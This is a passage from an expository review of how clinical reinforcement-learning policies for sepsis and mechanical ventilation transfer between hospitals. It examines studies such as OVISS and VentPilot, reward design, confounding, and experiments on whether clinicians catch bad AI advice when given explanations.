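Suppose the man with pneumonia arrives at a hospital that uses a sepsis policy trained in Boston. The hospital may differ only in its mix of patients. The frequency of each state, $d(s)$, then changes, but what happens to patients in a given state stays the same. If the policy's recommendation was right for a 64-year-old man with a blood pressure of 58 mmHg and a lactate of 4 mmol/L, it is still right however many such men the hospital treats.

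A treatment's average benefit changes with the mix of patients. Suppose a drug raises survival by 10 percentage points in patients under 65 and lowers it by 2 points in older patients. Giving it to everyone raises survival by 7.6 points in a cohort where 80% are under 65, but by only 1.6 points in a hospital where 30% are. An analyst can predict the second figure from the original records by weighting each younger patient by 0.3/0.8 and each older patient by 0.7/0.2. *Subgroup Identification and Individualized Treatment Policies* (2026) notes that such reweighting needs reliable information about the new population and is sensitive to extreme weights.

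Reweighting fails when a patient's state, or the recommended treatment in that state, is too rare in the records. Such a patient is outside the support, where the product of $d(s)$ and the behaviour policy $\mu(a \mid s)$ is close to zero.

Patients can also respond differently to treatment, which means the dynamics $P(s' \mid s,a)$ have changed. If the man has unrecorded heart failure, fluid that would help others in the same recorded state may fill his lungs. According to *Subgroup Identification and Individualized Treatment Policies*, a model can then rank patients wrongly even when the new population has a similar mix of patients, and analysts need to retrain it or formally analyse whether it still applies.

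Local practice, meaning the new hospital's own behaviour policy, affects a behaviour clone directly. It can affect a treatment policy indirectly, because outcomes in the records also depend on care the policy doesn't control. For example, a policy that relies on nurses noticing a falling blood pressure within minutes may do worse on a ward where they check it every hour.

Measurement practices can also differ, so two identical patients can have different recorded states. One hospital may measure lactate on arrival, while another measures it only if a doctor is worried. Finally, the goals of care may differ. The man might accept a higher risk of death to avoid long-term dependence on machines, and a reward learned from other patients' treatment would not include that preference.

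The table assumes the reward, policy and clone were correct for the cohort. A reward survives if it still represents the goal of treatment, a policy if it still gives the best treatment, and a clone if it still predicts what local doctors would do.

| What differs | Reward | Policy | Behaviour clone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mix of patients | Yes | Yes, but its average benefit changes | Yes, but its average accuracy changes |
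| Patient outside the support | Yes, if the goal is the same | Unknown | Unknown |
| Response to treatment | Yes, but it needs new dynamics | No | Only if doctors don't adapt |
| Local practice | Yes | Yes, if other care is similar | No |
| Measurement and recording | Only after translation | Only after translation | Only after translation |
| Goals of care | No | No | No |

The reward transfers most often, but this depends heavily on the assumption that it was correct. As the theorems on transfer showed, a reward can fit the cohort perfectly and still contain the cohort's dynamics. Such a reward fails when patients respond differently.

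### What a readable rule does with an unfamiliar patient

A decision tree applies the rule in a leaf to everyone who reaches it. Suppose one leaf recommends 500 mL of fluid for patients with a mean arterial pressure below 65 mmHg and a lactate above 4 mmol/L, and nearly all the training patients in that leaf had a lactate between 4 and 9. A patient with the same low pressure and a lactate of 18 would get the same recommendation. A patient who meets both criteria but weighs only 40 kg would also get it if the tree doesn't use weight.

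A linear rule instead extends the same straight line beyond the training range. Suppose the recommended vasopressor dose is $0.02 \times (65 - \text{pressure})$ µg/kg/min, learned from patients with pressures between 50 and 65. The rule gives 0.14 at a pressure of 58 and 0.70 at 30, more than twice its highest dose within the training range. At 80 it gives a negative dose.

Rules that produce probabilities can also give values closer to 0 or 1 as patients become less like those in the training data. Suppose the probability of giving a vasopressor is $\sigma(0.5 \times (\text{lactate} - 4))$. It is 50% at a lactate of 4 and 95% at 10, the highest value in the training data. At 20 it is 99.97%, although no patient in the training data had a lactate that high.

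Neural networks also extrapolate, often in ways that are harder to predict. A doctor can work out in advance what the tree or the linear rule would do at a lactate of 18, but can't tell from either printed rule whether the training data included values that high.

Adding those ranges would help with extreme values but not with unusual combinations. A blood pressure of 55 and a heart rate of 60 are each common in intensive care but less common together, because the heart usually speeds up when pressure falls. The combination may mean that the patient takes a beta blocker, a drug that prevents this. A patient can also be unusual in a variable the tree never uses, such as pregnancy, and then every branch on the path looks ordinary.

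### Translating a Boston score into Dutch records

Hospitals have to solve some of these problems before they can even test a model. *Transportability and Implementation Challenges of Early Warning Scores for Septic Shock* (Niemantsverdriet, Varkila and colleagues, 2022) describes an attempt to bring TREWScore, an early-warning score for septic shock, from Boston to a university hospital in Utrecht. The score predicts shock but doesn't recommend treatment, so it should be easier to move than a policy.

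Its developers had used 54 variables. In Utrecht, 31 were readily available and seven needed a change of units. The team had to construct 14 from other data and extract one from written text. They could not reproduce the last, the time since the first organ dysfunction, because the original paper did not define it clearly.

Even unit conversions matter for a readable rule. Creatinine was one of the seven variables, and 1.3 mg/dL in Boston equals 115 µmol/L in Utrecht. If someone missed the conversion, a tree that splits on creatinine above 2 would classify almost every Dutch patient as having kidney trouble, and a linear rule would make creatinine's contribution 88 times too large. Someone would probably notice errors this large, but a subtler one is possible with bilirubin, because the Utrecht team couldn't tell which form the Boston laboratory had measured.

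Other variables were entered in the database only after a doctor would need them. Utrecht doctors document chronic illnesses within 24 hours of admission to intensive care, so the information may be missing when the patient arrives. A test on old records could still use it and overstate how well the model would perform in practice.

The patients also seemed to differ. In Boston, 48% of intensive care stays involved mechanical ventilation, compared with 86% in Utrecht, where doctors reserve intensive care for sicker patients. Sepsis occurred in 32% of stays in Boston and 14% in Utrecht. But the Boston figure came from billing codes, while Utrecht staff assessed patients for sepsis every day, so the gap partly reflects how sepsis was recorded. Among patients who developed septic shock, the median time to its onset was 20 hours in Boston and 44 hours in Utrecht.

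Niemantsverdriet and colleagues decided not to validate the score because they doubted that its value to their hospital would justify the effort. Their study therefore doesn't show how accurate the score would have been, but it shows how much work a fair test of a published model can require. Missing variables also limited the Amsterdam test of the reward learned from discharge summaries, where *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* had to leave out clotting tests, carbon dioxide and a score for chronic illness.

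### Sepsis policies in Amsterdam and in emergency departments

Roggeveen, El Hassouni and colleagues (2020), in *Transatlantic transferability of a new reinforcement learning model for optimizing haemodynamic treatment*, moved a treatment policy between the same two countries. They trained a neural network on sepsis patients in MIMIC to recommend fluids and vasopressors, then applied it to AmsterdamUMCdb. Patients and doctors' treatment decisions differed markedly between the two hospitals, but the policy's estimated value was higher than the doctors' in both.

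The policy is not readable, so the team examined how its recommendations changed over the course of sepsis. The policy recommended starting treatment at sensible times and increasing it as patients became sicker. Like the AI Clinician, it recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than doctors gave.

The estimate held up despite differences in patient mix and local practice, which is encouraging. The result is weaker evidence about how patients respond to treatment, because the Amsterdam estimates came from off-policy evaluation and hidden confounding could have biased them. If sicker patients received more fluid in both hospitals for reasons that neither recorded, a policy that gave less fluid could look better in both.

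*Challenges with Reinforcement Learning Model Transportability for Sepsis Treatment in Emergency Care* (Nauka and colleagues, 2025) examined the AI Clinician's transfer from intensive care to emergency departments. The transfer seems likely to be difficult because the model groups patients using clusters built from intensive care records. These may not suit emergency patients, many of whom are at an earlier stage of sepsis and have received little or no fluid. Emergency staff have also measured fewer of the 48 variables. In Komorowski's test, even randomly missing values moved many records to a different cluster, and in an emergency department the gaps would be larger and far from random.

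The four-hour time step is another obstacle, because emergency staff may give two litres of fluid, start a vasopressor and send the patient to intensive care within a single step. A hospital could retrain the model on emergency records, but that would produce a new policy, and the results from intensive care would not apply to it.

Imitation models may be particularly vulnerable to a move because they learn local habits, but *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* provides little evidence that moving its imitation model made it worse. When the researchers applied the model to MIMIC-IV without retraining, its sensitivity to noise in creatinine, averaged over five training runs, was almost the same as on the original dataset. In a single trained version, sensitivity rose to 0.10 on MIMIC-IV, ten times that of the shielded model, which the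 researchers attributed to the imitation model's reliance on clinicians' past actions.

### A vasopressin rule tested in 227 other hospitals

Noradrenaline is the usual first vasopressor for septic shock. Guidelines suggest considering vasopressin, a hormone that also narrows the blood vessels, if blood pressure stays too low, but no trial has established the best time to start it. *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (OVISS; Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) used offline reinforcement learning to find a rule for when to start vasopressin.

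The team trained the model on 3,608 patients from five hospitals in California, all of whom were already receiving noradrenaline. It set aside another 628 Californian patients for validation and tested the model on 10,217 patients from 227 other American hospitals. The model recommends whether to start vasopressin each hour for up to 120 hours after the onset of shock, using 14 measurements that change over time and fixed characteristics such as age and chronic illness.

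In the external data, the rule would have changed treatment considerably. The table compares when doctors started vasopressin with when the rule would have.

| | Doctors | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Patients given vasopressin | 31% | 87% |
| Median time after onset of shock | 5 hours | 4 hours |
| Median noradrenaline dose (µg/kg/min) | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| Median organ-failure score (0–24) | 9 | 7 |
| Median lactate (mmol/L) | 3.6 | 2.5 |

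The rule differed from doctors' practice mainly in who gets vasopressin. It recommended the drug for 8,884 external patients, but doctors gave it to at most 2,362 of them. Following the rule would have meant treating more than 6,500 additional patients with vasopressin.

The rule's estimated return, calculated by weighted importance sampling, was 31 points higher than the doctors' (95% interval 15 to 52). In the small Californian validation group, the difference was 15 points, but the interval ran from −48 to 129.

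The researchers also compared hours in which the doctors' decision matched the rule with hours in which it didn't. After adjusting for recorded differences, they found lower odds of death when the two matched (odds ratio 0.81, 0.73 to 0.91). If a patient's risk of dying at a given time were 1% when the decision didn't match the rule, it would be about 0.81% when it did. The result was similar in all the external datasets.

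The test was narrower than the total of 227 hospitals implies. The eICU database accounts for 208 of them but supplied only 910 patients, about four per hospital if all of them contributed. The other 91% of patients came from one health system in Pennsylvania and one hospital in Boston.

#### A reward set by hand

The researchers chose the reward themselves, combining death in hospital with changes in lactate, blood pressure, organ-failure score and noradrenaline dose. *ABC'S of AI* (Murray, Bauer and colleagues, 2026), a guide for clinicians that uses OVISS as its example, reports that death scored −20 and a reduction in noradrenaline +1. It describes these weights as clinically intuitive but notes that no data supports the particular numbers.

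They also warn that small rewards can add up over many hours and outweigh the penalty for death. The discount factor of 0.99 makes this easier because it shrinks later penalties. Valued from the first hour, a penalty of −20 at the end of a 120-hour record is worth only $-20 \times 0.99^{119}$, or about −6.0. If each hourly reduction in noradrenaline earns +1, seven reductions in the first seven hours are worth about 6.8.

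This matters because vasopressin and noradrenaline both raise blood pressure, so a patient given vasopressin usually needs less noradrenaline. The reward may therefore favour vasopressin simply for replacing noradrenaline, whether or not the patient is better off. According to Murray and colleagues, drugs of this type reduced the need for noradrenaline and similar drugs in randomised trials, but the evidence that they reduce deaths is weak (relative risk 0.95, interval 0.87 to 1.04).

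Over 120 hours, the smaller parts of the reward can add up to outweigh death. A doctor who read the five parts would probably still approve of them all, because seeing the problem requires adding them up using the weights and the discount factor. Murray and colleagues suggest repeating the analysis with a reward in which the smaller parts can never outweigh death.

When Kalimouttou and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.95, the odds ratio was 0.91 and its interval included 1 (0.79 to 1.11). The result was also no longer statistically significant when they used two-hour steps or weighted all parts of the reward equally. Equal weighting makes death count for even less, so that test doesn't show whether the smaller rewards caused the original result. But an apparent benefit that depends on the step length and discount factor is a less secure basis for treating patients in other hospitals.

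#### Did the patients or the records differ?

The study's description of its cohorts shows large differences between the hospitals.

| | California (training) | Boston | eICU | Pennsylvania |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 3,608 | 3,056 | 910 | 6,251 |
| On a ventilator at onset of shock | 19% | 1% | 8% | 57% |
| On a ventilator at any time | 35% | 9% | 14% | 75% |
| Median lactate at onset (mmol/L) | 1.9 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 2.8 |
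| Median organ-failure score at onset | 5 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Given vasopressin by doctors | 25% | 48% | 20% | 24% |
| Died in hospital | 44% | 38% | 28% | 43% |

The ventilation figures are hard to believe, because they would make septic shock in Boston a very different condition from septic shock in Pennsylvania. Only 9% of the Boston patients in OVISS were on a ventilator, yet 16% received kidney replacement therapy, such as dialysis, and 38% died. The Utrecht team found that 48% of all intensive care stays at the same hospital involved mechanical ventilation, using an earlier version of the database whose years partly overlap with those of the OVISS data. Patients in septic shock should need ventilators more often than the average intensive care patient.

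The most likely explanation is that the study missed many ventilated patients in Boston, perhaps because the researchers searched the wrong part of the database. The published count of Boston patients ever on a ventilator is also suspect. It is 225, which is 7% of 3,056 rather than the reported 9%, and the same number appears for the Californian validation group.

Ventilation is one of the model's inputs, so the model would have treated many patients on a ventilator as breathing unaided. The error may also have lowered their organ-failure scores, because only patients on breathing support can get the highest marks for lung failure. In Pennsylvania, patients whose doctors started vasopressin had a median score of 7, compared with 13 in eICU. Yet the Pennsylvania patients had a higher lactate (4.7 compared with 3.2) and a similar noradrenaline dose (0.60 compared with 0.68). They were probably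 not so much healthier, which suggests that the datasets measure organ failure differently.

If a decision tree recommended vasopressin at an organ-failure score above 8, it would treat most of those eICU patients but fewer than half of those in Pennsylvania. Doctors in both places would find the rule readable and the threshold sensible, but they could not see this difference by reading it.

The definition of shock raises similar doubts. The usual criteria, Sepsis-3, require a lactate above 2 mmol/L as well as a vasopressor, but the median lactate at onset was below 2 in California, Boston and eICU. Some patients may have met the criteria with a measurement taken at another time. Murray and colleagues argue that the Boston and eICU data aren't sufficient to identify septic shock reliably by these criteria. About a quarter of the Boston patients also have a lactate between 1.7 and 1.8, which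 could mean that missing values were replaced with a typical one.

Some of the differences are probably real. Doctors in Boston gave vasopressin to about twice as large a share of patients as doctors elsewhere, and they started it at a median noradrenaline dose of 0.28, less than half the dose in Pennsylvania. Vasopressin records need less interpretation than organ-failure scores, so this looks like a difference in practice. The rule still recommended vasopressin for 87% to 89% of patients in every external dataset. It is either robust to all the differences between the hospitals or close to recommending vasopressin for everyone.

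#### What doctors can read of the rule

The rule itself is not readable, so the researchers explained it with Shapley values. These take the difference between the model's output for one patient and its average output, and assign part of that difference to each of the patient's features. The most influential features were the time since the onset of shock, the organ-failure score, the noradrenaline dose and lactate.

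These are plausible, but this ranking, like those in other sepsis studies, doesn't give a doctor the rule itself. It also can't show whether the organ-failure score means something different at another hospital.

A simple rule would be easier to check than the complex model if it performed as well. The study tested three such rules: starting vasopressin at a lactate above 4 mmol/L, at a noradrenaline dose above 0.7 µg/kg/min, or when mean pressure is below 65 mmHg at least 12 hours after the onset of shock. All three did worse than the doctors. Murray and colleagues object that these rules start treatment later than current guidelines and evidence suggest. They propose a lactate above 2 mmol/L, a noradrenaline dose above 0.25 µg/kg/min, or six hours after onset as fairer comparisons. Without that comparison, it is unclear whether the complex model would help patients more than a simple rule.

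#### Subgroups

The researchers found no significant differences by sex, race or age in how often the rule recommended vasopressin or in its estimated benefit. This is somewhat reassuring for large groups, but the only race categories were Black, White, and other or unknown. The last category contained 45% of the training patients and combined Asian, Hispanic and Native American patients with people whose race was not recorded. The study included no hospitals in low- or middle-income countries.

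Age, sex and race also don't identify patients who respond unusually to vasopressin. Cirrhosis, or severe scarring of the liver, might cause such a response. In OVISS, the odds of needing kidney replacement therapy were less than half as high when treatment matched the rule (odds ratio 0.47, interval 0.46 to 0.49). *Early adjunctive vasopressin was not associated with a lower 7-day risk* studied patients with cirrhosis who were receiving noradrenaline. It compared those who started vasopressin within six hours with those who did not, and found no reduction in the need for kidney replacement over the next week. The researchers repeated the analysis in a second, multicentre database.

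That study doesn't directly contradict OVISS. It didn't require patients to have sepsis, some of the comparison group received vasopressin later, and, like OVISS, it relied on old records. But it gives doctors reason not to assume that the average benefit in OVISS applies to a patient with cirrhosis. The benefit to the kidneys may not be real for other patients either. The Bottom Line's clinical review, *OVISS*, notes that earlier randomised trials found little improvement in kidney function. The interval in OVISS is also surprisingly narrow, given that only about 1,900 of the external patients ever had kidney replacement.

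#### Checks for confounding

The study reports an E-value of 1.46. To calculate an E-value, researchers first express the result as a risk ratio above 1. When an outcome is common, the square root of the odds ratio approximates the risk ratio, so here $RR = 1/\sqrt{0.81} \approx 1.11$. The formula is then

$$E = RR + \sqrt{RR\,(RR - 1)} = 1.11 + \sqrt{1.11 \times 0.11} \approx 1.46$$

An unrecorded factor with a risk ratio of 1.46 for both agreement with the rule and death could therefore explain the whole result. A factor with ratios of about 1.27 could extend the interval to include no effect, and that isn't a strong association in septic shock. Murray and colleagues list several factors missing from the data, including early antibiotics, bacterial culture results and whether doctors had removed the source of infection.

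When the researchers also added hospital and intensive care unit characteristics to their model, the odds ratio in Pennsylvania was 0.87, with an interval that just included 1 (0.75 to 1.01).

Finally, they ran two falsification tests, which check for an association where none should exist. In one, they replaced the outcome with whether a patient died in an odd or an even time block, and found no significant association with following the rule. But this test couldn't have detected the main danger, that differences in severity distorted the original comparison, because sicker patients are no more likely to die in odd blocks than in even ones.

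The other test replaced the rule with one that starts vasopressin in everyone two hours after the onset of shock. This rule had no significant association with death either (odds ratio 1.10, interval 0.94 to 1.30). It makes sense as a falsification test only if it has no real effect on survival, which is a strange assumption given that, under the study's own rule, 87% of patients would get the drug, at a median of four hours.

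#### What the trials suggest

Randomised trials avoid this kind of confounding because chance decides who receives the drug. *The Eight Unanswered and Answered Questions about the Use of Vasopressors* reports that none of the trials that added vasopressin to noradrenaline found an overall improvement in survival. But one of them, VASST, found fewer deaths with vasopressin among patients with less severe shock, who were receiving less than 15 µg of noradrenaline per minute (26.5% compared with 35.7%, p = 0.05). For a 77 kg patient, that limit is about 0.19 µg/kg/min, close to the median noradrenaline dose at which the OVISS rule would start vasopressin.

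The trial therefore gives some support to starting vasopressin earlier. However, the evidence that the effect differs between less and more severe shock is weak (p = 0.10), and the finding needs confirmation in a new trial. Kalimouttou and colleagues call for randomised trials before anyone uses their rule at the bedside. They acknowledge that the rule does not cover the dose of vasopressin or when to stop it, and that they had no data on survivors' long-term outcomes.

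### Ventilator settings in Seoul and at the Mayo Clinic

VentPilot, which Lee and colleagues published on 1 October 2026, recommends ventilator settings. It learns from patient records by offline reinforcement learning and takes account of intensive care doctors' preferences. Nonalgorithmic's *VentPilot's ventilator-free days were an association. What would make them a benefit?* (2026) reports that the team developed the system using records from 3,002 adults and tested it on 283 patients at Seoul National University Hospital and 1,011 at the Mayo Clinic in the United States.

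The main outcome was ventilator-free days, usually defined as days alive and off the ventilator in the first four weeks. Patients whose care more closely resembled VentPilot's recommendations had 5.0 more such days in Seoul and 3.1 more at the Mayo Clinic, after weighting for recorded differences. The system also scored higher than the doctors in fitted Q-evaluation, but that score was based on the study's own reward.

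These figures do not show how many days VentPilot would save, because nobody treated these patients according to its advice. Nonalgorithmic, written by a researcher whose group works on similar methods, suggests that agreement with the system may be more common in patients who were easier to manage. Doctors may also have chosen a setting because of a change the data captured poorly. Lee and colleagues acknowledge the limits of old records and call for further clinical evaluation.

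The fall from 5.0 to 3.1 days is also hard to interpret. It might reflect different patients, different ventilation practice or less complete records in the United States, or it might be chance, since the 5.0-day figure comes from only 283 patients.

### What agreement between hospitals can show

OVISS and VentPilot both found the same direction of effect in hospitals that had no part in training. A pattern produced by chance in one cohort, by the habits of a few doctors, or by one hospital's software would probably disappear in another cohort, so these explanations are unlikely.

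Agreement does much less to rule out confounding that the hospitals share. To see how large the effect could be, suppose half of ventilated patients are stable and have 20 ventilator-free days, while the other half are unstable and have 8, whatever settings their doctors choose. The records don't distinguish the two groups. In the first hospital, treatment matches the system's advice for 80% of stable patients and 40% of unstable ones. In the second, the figures are 70% and 45%.

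| | First hospital | Second hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Average days when treatment matched | 16.0 | 15.3 |
| Average days when it did not | 11.0 | 12.2 |
| Difference | 5.0 | 3.1 |

The invented system has no effect on anyone, yet it reproduces both of VentPilot's figures. Those two results could therefore occur without any benefit if the recorded measurements miss enough of what makes a patient stable, though VentPilot may still be useful.

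The OVISS results may have a similar explanation. In any hospital, some patients are dying despite treatment, and their doctors may decide not to add another drug. The rule would still recommend vasopressin for many of them, so their treatment would differ from the rule's recommendation shortly before they died. None of the variables named in the article records such a decision. Kalimouttou and colleagues also suggest that doctors who start vasopressin early may watch their patients more closely. This closer attention would then make the rule look good in California, Boston and Pennsylvania.

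Even very close agreement between databases doesn't protect against a bias they share. In *Development and validation of a reinforcement learning algorithm*, Peine, Hallawa and colleagues (2021) tested VentAI, another system for choosing ventilator settings, on two American databases. Its estimated return was 83.3 in one and 84.1 in the other, compared with 51.1 for doctors. VentAI avoided high concentrations of oxygen. Doctors everywhere give more oxygen to patients whose lungs are failing, and these patients often die. If the recorded state doesn't fully describe how badly the lungs are failing, avoiding high oxygen will look beneficial by a similar amount in every database.

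Results from several hospitals would be more convincing if doctors' reasons for choosing the treatment differed between hospitals. Suppose doctors in one hospital add vasopressin when they are worried about a patient, while another hospital's protocol requires it once noradrenaline reaches a set dose. A doctor's unrecorded impression would affect treatment much less in the second hospital. If early vasopressin was associated with fewer deaths in both, confounding by those impressions would be a less plausible explanation.

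Zhao (2026), in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, argues that validation should cover not only different hospitals but also different years, staffing levels, protocols, record systems and available treatments. A policy that does well in two hospitals with many nurses and the same record system has passed a narrower test than one that does well on a short-staffed ward with its own software.

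A policy that changes treatment also changes which states patients reach, and old records may contain few patients in those states, however many hospitals supply them. Zhao therefore treats the distance between a policy and current practice as a sign of how much of the policy remains untested. By that measure, much of the OVISS rule is untested. If doctors gave vasopressin to 87% of patients instead of 31%, they would soon be treating many people who were on low doses of both drugs with only mild organ failure. The model would have to recommend their next treatment, but few such patients appear in the records of any of the 232 hospitals.

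## Whether clinicians catch bad recommendations by reading the model

The last premise in the argument for trust is that a doctor who can read the model will notice a bad recommendation before following it. Suppose a decision tree recommends more fluid for the man with pneumonia and unrecorded heart failure. His doctor would have to look at the branch that led to the recommendation, understand that it does not account for heart failure, know or suspect that he has it, and then give less fluid than the tree recommends. If doctors completed each step 90% of the time, independently of the others, they would complete all four about 66% of the time.

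A doctor can also reject bad advice without reading the model if the dose looks wrong. So an experiment in which doctors reject bad advice doesn't prove that an explanation helped them.

### Poor advice in complex sepsis cases

Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, tested a system that performs worst for the patients doctors find hardest. For each patient, the system finds the 100 most similar patients in MIMIC-IV and recommends whichever of 12 combinations of fluid and vasopressor treatment had the lowest death rate among them. Across 6,928 held-out patients, its estimated value was 2.97 points higher than the clinicians', on a scale where survival scores 15 and death scores −15. For patients who often had abnormal results in many organ systems, it was 2.98 points lower than the clinicians'.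 That estimate is too uncertain to show that the advice was worse than the clinicians' decisions (95% interval −6.24 to 1.38), but the system did significantly worse for these patients than for the others.

The researchers then asked 228 American critical care physicians to choose treatments for complex written cases. They randomly assigned each physician to see one recommended treatment, two or three options to consider, or up to three options to avoid. Each physician also decided one case without advice. Five experts who had not seen the advice rated every possible treatment, and a decision counted as optimal if it had the highest rating for that case.

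| Advice | Physicians' optimal decisions | If they had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians who saw a single recommendation did much better than the recommendation itself. But no type of advice made a significant difference compared with no advice, so the study doesn't show that the system improved care.

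The physicians didn't simply recognise bad advice and ignore it. Those who saw a single recommendation chose exactly that treatment in 26.8% of decisions, compared with 8.0% for unaided physicians, and the increase was not significantly smaller when the advice was poor. But poor advice also seemed to lead more of them to a neighbouring treatment, such as one with the recommended fluid but a different vasopressor plan, and these were optimal far more often than more distant treatments. A few physicians wrote that the advice made them think harder about the patient. One wrote, "I felt like someone else was watching over me judging my decision".

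The physicians did this with almost no explanation of the advice, only a short statement that it was based on deaths among 100 similar patients. But the case descriptions included examination and imaging findings from doctors' notes, so the physicians could correct the advice using what they knew about the patient.

They could question even that short statement. One screen showed a recommendation to stop fluids and reduce all vasopressors, on the grounds that similar patients treated this way had the lowest risk of death. Doctors usually do this for patients who are already recovering, so a reader who knows about confounding would doubt that the treatment itself lowered the risk.

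### Looking at the explanation

*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) reports on an experiment with 38 intensive care physicians in a simulated ward, which had a mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. Each physician prescribed fluid and noradrenaline for six patients, saw a recommendation, and could then change the doses. The researchers wrote the recommendations themselves and made two of the six unsafe, with extreme overdoses or underdoses.

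Each recommendation came with four explanations: how much better the recommended dose was than the alternatives, how it would change the predicted risk of death, which five measurements mattered most, and which three training examples most influenced the advice.

*Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) analysed where 19 of these physicians looked. They looked at the AI screen an average of 962 times when the advice was unsafe and 704 times when it was safe. Almost all of the extra looks were at the recommended dose. Each explanation received an average of 94 looks with unsafe advice and 75 with safe advice. This difference was not statistically significant, but the sample was too small to rule out a real one. Physicians' usefulness ratings for each explanation didn't correlate with how much they looked at it.

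The physicians also did not look back at the chart or the monitor significantly more often after unsafe advice. They seem to have recognised the extreme doses without investigating why the system had recommended them. A 500 mL dose of fluid would be ordinary for someone with the blood pressure and lactate of the man with pneumonia, so his doctor would have less reason to look at the explanation, even though the dose could be dangerous for him.

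### Understanding what the explanation implies

A doctor may look at a model's explanation and still miss a fault in the model. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, using diagnostic models, some of which they had deliberately biased. Clinicians at hospitals in 13 American states saw the models' predictions with or without image-based explanations. Normal predictions with explanations raised diagnostic accuracy by 4.4 percentage points compared with no AI help. Biased predictions lowered it by 11.3 points, and explanations did not prevent the harm.

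According to e-HAIL's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, an article from the researchers' university, some explanations gave a visible clue to the bias by highlighting low bone density in patients over 80, which was irrelevant to the diagnosis. A highlighted area shows where the model got useful information, but a doctor still has to work out what that information was. A decision tree that printed "age over 80" would make the bias easier to see, so this experiment is weaker evidence against models that are interpretable by design.

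Ranking the measurements that most influenced a recommendation leaves even more for the doctor to infer. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023) compared what 86 intensive care doctors prescribed in 16 cases each, with and without advice from the AI Clinician. Seeing the recommended dose shifted their fluid prescriptions by an average of 90 mL per hour. The average shift was similar, at 85 mL per hour, when they also saw a ranking. Several doctors said the highest-ranked measurements didn't seem physiologically plausible. The study had no agreed correct dose, so it can't show whether the doctors should have followed the advice less.

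In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) had lay people estimate apartment prices with help from a linear formula simple enough to read in full. People who could see a formula with only a few features were better at predicting its output. But seeing how the formula worked made people worse at correcting its large errors on unusual apartments, such as one with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The researchers suspected that the extra information distracted them. Doctors may do better with patients than lay people did with apartments, but the result shows that understanding a formula doesn't guarantee noticing where it fails.

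Some explanations do help. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) describes a study in which radiologists were more accurate and more receptive to advice when explanations pointed to features of the image in front of them than when explanations relied on typical examples. The radiologists were largely unaware that the type of explanation influenced them. Being more receptive helps only when the advice is right. In another study, reviewed in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, AI predictions raised the accuracy of 35 neurosurgeons from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding explanations raised it to 88.5%, but this further gain was not statistically significant.

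The quality of an explanation can matter as well. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026) gave eight clinicians 40 diabetes cases and measured how far their insulin doses were from an expert panel's. The average error was 1.14 units without AI, 1.01 with a recommended dose, and 0.89 with both a recommended dose and an explanation, though the improvement from adding the explanation was not significant. In ten cases, the researchers scrambled the explanations without telling the clinicians, and the benefit shrank or became a harm, especially for junior clinicians.

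That result is hard to interpret because the study's measure of benefit combined accuracy with confidence. A clinician who became less confident after noticing that an explanation made no sense would score lower, even though doubt was the right response.

### Knowing something that contradicts the advice

In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021) asked 220 clinicians, mostly psychiatrists, to choose antidepressants for patients using written descriptions that contained the information they needed. One wrong recommendation was venlafaxine for a patient whose description mentioned heart disease caused by high blood pressure, which made the drug a less suitable choice.

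Five experts scored each choice from 0 (poor) to 1 (best). Clinicians averaged 0.36 without advice, 0.38 with correct advice and 0.30 with wrong advice. They averaged 0.26 when the wrong advice came with a list of the patient features that had supposedly produced it, and 0.33 when it came instead with relevant prescribing rules, such as favouring sedating drugs for patients with insomnia. Only the score with the feature list was significantly lower than the score without advice, and the types of explanation did not differ significantly. The study shows that the explanations did not protect clinicians from wrong advice, but it is weak evidence that they made the advice more persuasive. Clinicians were also about as confident with wrong advice as without any.

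Following automated advice despite evidence against it is called automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a study in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestions were wrong, the accuracy of inexperienced radiologists fell from 79.7% to 19.8%, and that of very experienced ones from 82.3% to 45.5%. The first ten suggestions had all been correct, which may have led the radiologists to rely on them.

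Experience seems to protect doctors in other settings too. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) reports on skin-disease experiments in which explanations increased automation bias among lay people, while experienced physicians were better at resisting wrong advice. It also concludes that explanations can change how much weight clinicians give to advice without helping them tell good advice from bad. But even an experienced doctor may have treated few patients with a particular rare condition, so doctors may know least about the same patients for whom a model has the least data.

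*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether doctors can learn from outcomes which patients a model misjudges. The study used 105 physicians and an invented disease. An AI system had supposedly labelled 30 patients as highly sensitive to a drug and 30 as not very sensitive. The labels did not predict the drug's effect, because 70% of patients in both groups recovered with the drug and 20% without it. The physicians decided whether to treat each patient and immediately saw whether the patient recovered.

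The physicians treated 89% of the patients labelled as highly sensitive and 56% of the others. At those rates, about 65% of the first group and 48% of the second would recover, because more of the first group received the drug. The false labels would therefore appear to be right unless a physician compared the treated patients in one group with those in the other. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the first group and 51 for the second, although the correct answer was 50 for both.

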